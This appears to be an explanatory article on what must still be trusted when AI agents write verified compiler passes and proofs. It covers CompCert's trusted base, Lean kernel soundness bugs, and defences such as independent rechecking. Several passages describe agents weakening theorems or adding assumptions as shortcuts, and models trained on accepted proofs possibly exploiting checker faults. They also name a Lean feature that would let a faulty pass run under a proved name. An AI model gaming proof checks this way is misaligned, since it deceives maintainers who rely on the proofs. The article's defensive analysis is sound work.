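Wang and colleagues left most of the auditing to agents. No audit finding went to the expert for a decision, but the expert decided when the review was good enough. In the final round, 25 units had no accepted result, and the expert waived two planned final checks after a limited repair. Wang and colleagues do not count those checks as passed.

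These positions differ partly because the agents had different amounts of freedom. The CertiCoq agent wrote its own theorem statements, so somebody had to read them. If a pass must meet a fixed contract, Rinard's rule is safe for the pass and its proof, but the semantics need more than a quick scan because every later theorem depends on them. Reading every proof is unrealistic for a development as large as the CompCert port. Reviewers could instead use software to find theorems with suspiciously short proofs and concentrate on those.

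Agents are most convincing as reviewers when they have something to compare with, as Wang and colleagues' agents did with the original Rocq files. Giving each reviewer a narrow task also seems to help, because *QED* reports that a single agent repeatedly missed critical problems when asked to check everything.

For Solidity, the only reference is the standard compiler. In Paradigm's contest to find errors in its Solidity semantics, an automatic test confirms that the semantics and the compiler disagree on a submitted program. An AI agent then reviews the case and either corrects the semantics or passes the case to a person. Paradigm therefore lets an agent edit the specification, but only after a test has shown an error in it.

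## What still has to be trusted when an AI wrote the proof?

Even when a pass has the right theorem and a proof that the kernel accepts, someone who compiles a C program with it still relies on the kernel, on the definitions of C and assembly language, and on the software that reads the source file and writes the machine code. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined each of these parts and collected its known faults. They also covered two extended versions of CompCert, including CompCert-KVX, which adds optimisations and supports a processor made by Kalray.

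### The trusted base of CompCert

| Layer | What the user relies on | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq's logic and kernel | The kernel accepts only valid proofs | About one critical bug a year in Rocq, none known to affect CompCert |
| Axioms | They do not contradict each other | None known |
| Extraction to OCaml, OCaml's compiler and runtime | The running compiler computes the function that the proof is about | None known to cause wrong code |
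| Parsing, elaboration and the semantics of C | The theorem is about the program the user wrote | An array had 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Model of external calls | Libraries behave as the semantics assumes | In the model, `malloc` never fails |
| Semantics of assembly | Instructions do what the semantics says | Incomplete lists of overwritten registers |
| Expansion and printing of assembly | The text matches the proved program | CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and" |
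| Assembler and linker | The machine code matches the text | None in the study |

Many critical bugs in Rocq's kernel concern the rules that keep its logic consistent. Others were in the fast evaluators that Rocq uses for proofs by computation. One of the consistency rules requires every function to terminate. Without it, a user could define a function by f(n) = f(n) and declare that it returns a proof of any statement. Rocq has an option that switches this rule off. Its separate checker, `coqchk`, lists every use of the option, and CompCert has none.

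CompCert runs as an OCaml program, so extraction removes the proofs from its Rocq code and translates the rest into OCaml. A Rocq function always returns the same result for the same argument, but an OCaml function may not. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an OCaml function that counts its own calls, so it returns 1 the first time and 2 the second. If Rocq code calls it twice and compares the results, they can be proved equal in Rocq but differ when the program runs. CompCert's register allocator is OCaml code with some variables that persist between calls. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely to lead to wrong code, but say it is not obviously impossible.

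The array fault shows what can happen before the proof begins:

```c
char t[] = {1, 2, 3};
int main(void) {
  char t[] = {1, 2, 3, 4}, s[sizeof(t)];
  return sizeof(s);
}
```

In standard C, `sizeof(t)` refers to the inner `t`, so the program returns 4. CompCert used the outer one and returned 3. CompCert's parser has a correctness proof, but elaboration, the step that simplifies the syntax tree and adds types, does not. The theorem held for the program that elaboration produced, which differed from the one in the file.

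Most of the faults were at the other end of the compiler. CompCert's last proved language contains pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", which unproved OCaml code expands into real instructions. On four processor architectures, the code that expands the memory copy checked incorrectly whether two registers were the same. The compiler then emitted wrong code, and neither the assembler nor the linker reported an error. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute such faults to ordinary causes, such as tedious code with many cases and too few systematic tests. They found no faults in the verified parts, in extraction or in the axioms that connect Rocq to OCaml code. They suspect that researchers pay more attention to extraction and axioms than the record justifies.

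### What random testing found

The random tests of C compilers that Yang and colleagues published in 2011 point to the same layers. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes their finding that the errors they saw in the middle of every other compiler they tested were absent from CompCert. They did find errors in CompCert's unproved parts. For example, an early PowerPC version produced address offsets too large for the instruction, and the assembler rejected them. Similar mistakes appeared later in CompCert for 64-bit ARM and in CakeML for MIPS processors.

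CompCert-KVX's developers continue this kind of testing. They compile random programs with both GCC and their own compiler, run the results on a simulated processor and compare checksums. Random programs exposed the "nand" mistake, which had gone unnoticed because few programs contain an expression of the form `~(a & b)`. Another printing mistake put the arguments of some combined multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer asks for them by name, so a test generator can find the mistake only if it is written to request them.

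Some users avoid the unproved parts where they can. TELEPERM XS is a control platform for safety systems in nuclear power plants. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), its core software uses no CompCert extensions that lack a proof.

### Replacing extraction

CakeML's developers removed extraction from the trusted base by compiling the compiler inside HOL4:

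1. The compiler is a function defined in HOL4's logic.
2. A tool translates this function into a CakeML program and proves that the program computes the function.
3. HOL4 applies the compiler function to that program. The result is a theorem stating which bytes of machine code the compiler produces for itself.
4. By the compiler's correctness theorem, these bytes behave like the CakeML program, so they compute the original function.

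The user still has to trust HOL4's kernel, the processor models, the operating system, and a small amount of unproved code for external calls. After adding a pass, the developers must repeat the self-compilation, or the running compiler will not contain the new pass.

*Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a verified compiler from a subset of Rocq's language to assembly. CompCert's developers could not use it without first rewriting CompCert's OCaml parts in Rocq. Monniaux and Boulmé also doubt that avoiding OCaml always makes a system safer. Machine instructions and the interface to the operating system are hard to model correctly, and far more people have tested OCaml's compiler through everyday use than have tested a code generator for a few verified projects.

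CompCert4Lean keeps most of CompCert's trusted base, including the semantics and the unproved code before and after the verified passes. Wang and colleagues list three changes:

- Lean's kernel and three axioms replace Rocq's kernel and the four logical axioms that CompCert uses.
- Lean's compiler and runtime replace extraction and OCaml's compiler and runtime. Lean's compiler generates C, so an ordinary C compiler builds the verified one.
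- Unproved code passes programs between the Lean part and the OCaml front end and printer that the port still uses. A generator produced the conversion code from the type definitions, and all compilations in the comparison with CompCert went through it without error.

Lean's runtime has had faults. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports one from April 2026 in which a program can overwrite memory by trying to read an extremely large number of bytes from a file. A compiler that reads files normally wouldn't trigger it, but no theorem about the compiler rules out such faults.

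### Valid proofs that rely on a wrong model

A mistake in the semantics may be harmless until someone adds a pass that depends on it. On 64-bit ARM and RISC-V processors, a function call puts the return address in a register. A function normally saves this register to the stack, but one that calls no other function could skip this step and run faster. CompCert's semantics for these processors once failed to mention that some pseudo-instructions overwrite the register. With a pass that skips the save, a function containing such a pseudo-instruction would run like this:

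| Moment | Register in the semantics | Register on the processor |
|---|---|---|
| On entry | Return address | Return address |
| After the pseudo-instruction | Return address | Another number |
| On return | Control goes back to the caller | Control jumps to the wrong place |

Monniaux and Boulmé point out that every proof would have succeeded. CompCert did not perform this optimisation on those processors, so no release produced wrong code for this reason.

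CompCert's model of `malloc` leaves a similar gap. Careful C programmers check whether `malloc` has returned a null pointer, which means that no memory was available. In CompCert's semantics `malloc` never returns a null pointer, so a pass could delete the check and still have a valid proof. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert optimisation that does this.

An AI agent could write either pass without intending to cheat. If it keeps whatever makes programs faster and passes the kernel, it will try optimisations that CompCert's developers never tried, and some may depend on rules of the semantics that no earlier proof used. When maintainers accept a new pass, they could therefore list the rules that its proof is the first to use, and check them against the processor's manual or test them on the processor. Monniaux and Boulmé consider testing the assembly model against the real platform the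 most important way to increase trust in CompCert.

### Searching for faults in the proof assistant

Monniaux and Boulmé worry little about Rocq's kernel because they assume that CompCert's developers are honest. For a kernel bug to go unnoticed, an honest developer would have to trigger it by accident, in code that looks innocent to readers, and the resulting miscompilation would have to be too rare for tests to find. This argument does not cover an agent that tries thousands of proofs and keeps the ones the kernel accepts. It also does not cover a model that was rewarded in training for accepted proofs, because a proof accepted by mistake earns the same reward.

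In 2026, people working with AI tools found several such faults in Lean. In its release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated 22 July, Lean's non-profit developer, the Lean FRO, credits Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a kernel fault that let someone prove any statement, even a false one. To use it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. This is possible because Lean's proof commands are programs that run while Lean builds a project.

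The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, according to skybrian's excerpts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

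The 10 August release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list fixes for both faults and for three other soundness faults. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked. The cause was a fault in a basic string function. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel's logic was sound, so a false proof can appear valid even when the kernel works correctly.

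In these cases, people reported faults; agents did not use them to get a bad compiler pass accepted. The agents in the compiler projects took easier shortcuts, such as weakening a theorem or adding an assumption. Once maintainers freeze the statements, an agent that can't prove one has fewer easy shortcuts left and may be more inclined to exploit faults in the proof assistant. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether this will happen with Lean. Max, a co-author, expects it to, because reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the soundness faults it has reported to the Lean FRO.

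### Checking the proof again

The Lean FRO recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator works on an exported copy of the finished proof, outside the process that ran the author's programs, and checks that the proof proves exactly the expected statement. This stops the first July fault and two of the three additional faults fixed in August. It doesn't stop the fault behind the Collatz proof or the remaining August fault, because in those cases the kernel accepts an invalid proof.

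A different kernel may reject such a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, and the external checker nanoda did not have the fault behind the Collatz proof. But the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn that a single proof can exploit one fault in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in the external checker. Kumar demonstrated this with a nanoda fault that its developers had just fixed. A second kernel is therefore good protection against accidents, but weaker against an author who can search both programs for faults.

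Some checkers are also less independent than they seem. Lean4Lean is a Lean kernel written in Lean, but its developers derived it directly from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says Lean4Lean therefore probably shares some of that kernel's bugs.

A recent example from mathematics shows how thorough a second check can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the checks that followed. An isolated rebuild at MIT produced a byte-for-byte identical file, comparator confirmed the statement, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. All the available kernels accepted it, and nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 threads. At the same rate per line, nanoda would check CompCert4Lean's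 392,000 lines in less than an hour on a single thread. This estimate is rough, because the time also depends on what the proofs contain, but it suggests that it would be practical for maintainers to re-check the whole compiler for every new pass.

Lean normally doesn't recheck the proofs in compiled files when it loads them, so maintainers should accept only source files, delete any compiled ones and build on an isolated machine. They should also read the list of axioms from the exported proof, since a malicious program could alter the list Lean prints during the build.

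### Restricting what the author may use

Maintainers can also forbid language features that make a proof harder to trust. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that Lean's developers introduced soundness bugs when they extended the kernel for Lean 4 with additions such as faster arithmetic on large numbers and new features for data types. Banning all such features is impractical because ordinary Lean code uses them. Maintainers can more easily ban new proof commands and any option that turns off a check.

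Lean also lets an author attach a separate implementation to a function. The theorem is then about the original definition, but the compiled program runs the replacement. One mechanism for this, which Wang and colleagues used to speed up their compiler, requires a proof that the two are equal. Another requires no proof. An agent could use it to run a faulty pass under the name of a proved one without adding an axiom to the theorem, so maintainers should forbid it in submitted passes.

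Passes that rely on a verified checker need restrictions too. In CompCert, the unproved OCaml code runs in the same process as the checker. Normal OCaml code cannot corrupt the checker's memory, but OCaml has unsafe features that can. An agent writing such a pass should not be allowed to use those features or change variables that the rest of the compiler reads. Running the pass as a separate program and sending only its output to the checker would enforce both rules.

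### Layers that do not depend on the author

*QED at Large* divides the trusted base of verified software into formal models, components without a model, and the tools that check proofs. The proof's author matters most for the tools, because a determined author can search them for faults. The models contain the same mistakes whoever writes the pass, although a new pass may be the first to depend on one. Components without a model, such as the assembler and linker, work the same way whether an expert or an agent wrote the pass. More testing of the printer, for example, would find mistakes like "nand" in either case.

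This changes if the agent also writes the unproved components, as it did for Axon. Rinard kept Axon's parser and printer as simple as possible for this reason. His agent could also write Axon programs directly as syntax trees, the form the proof starts from. He suggests that a compiler may not need a parser at all when agents write the source programs.
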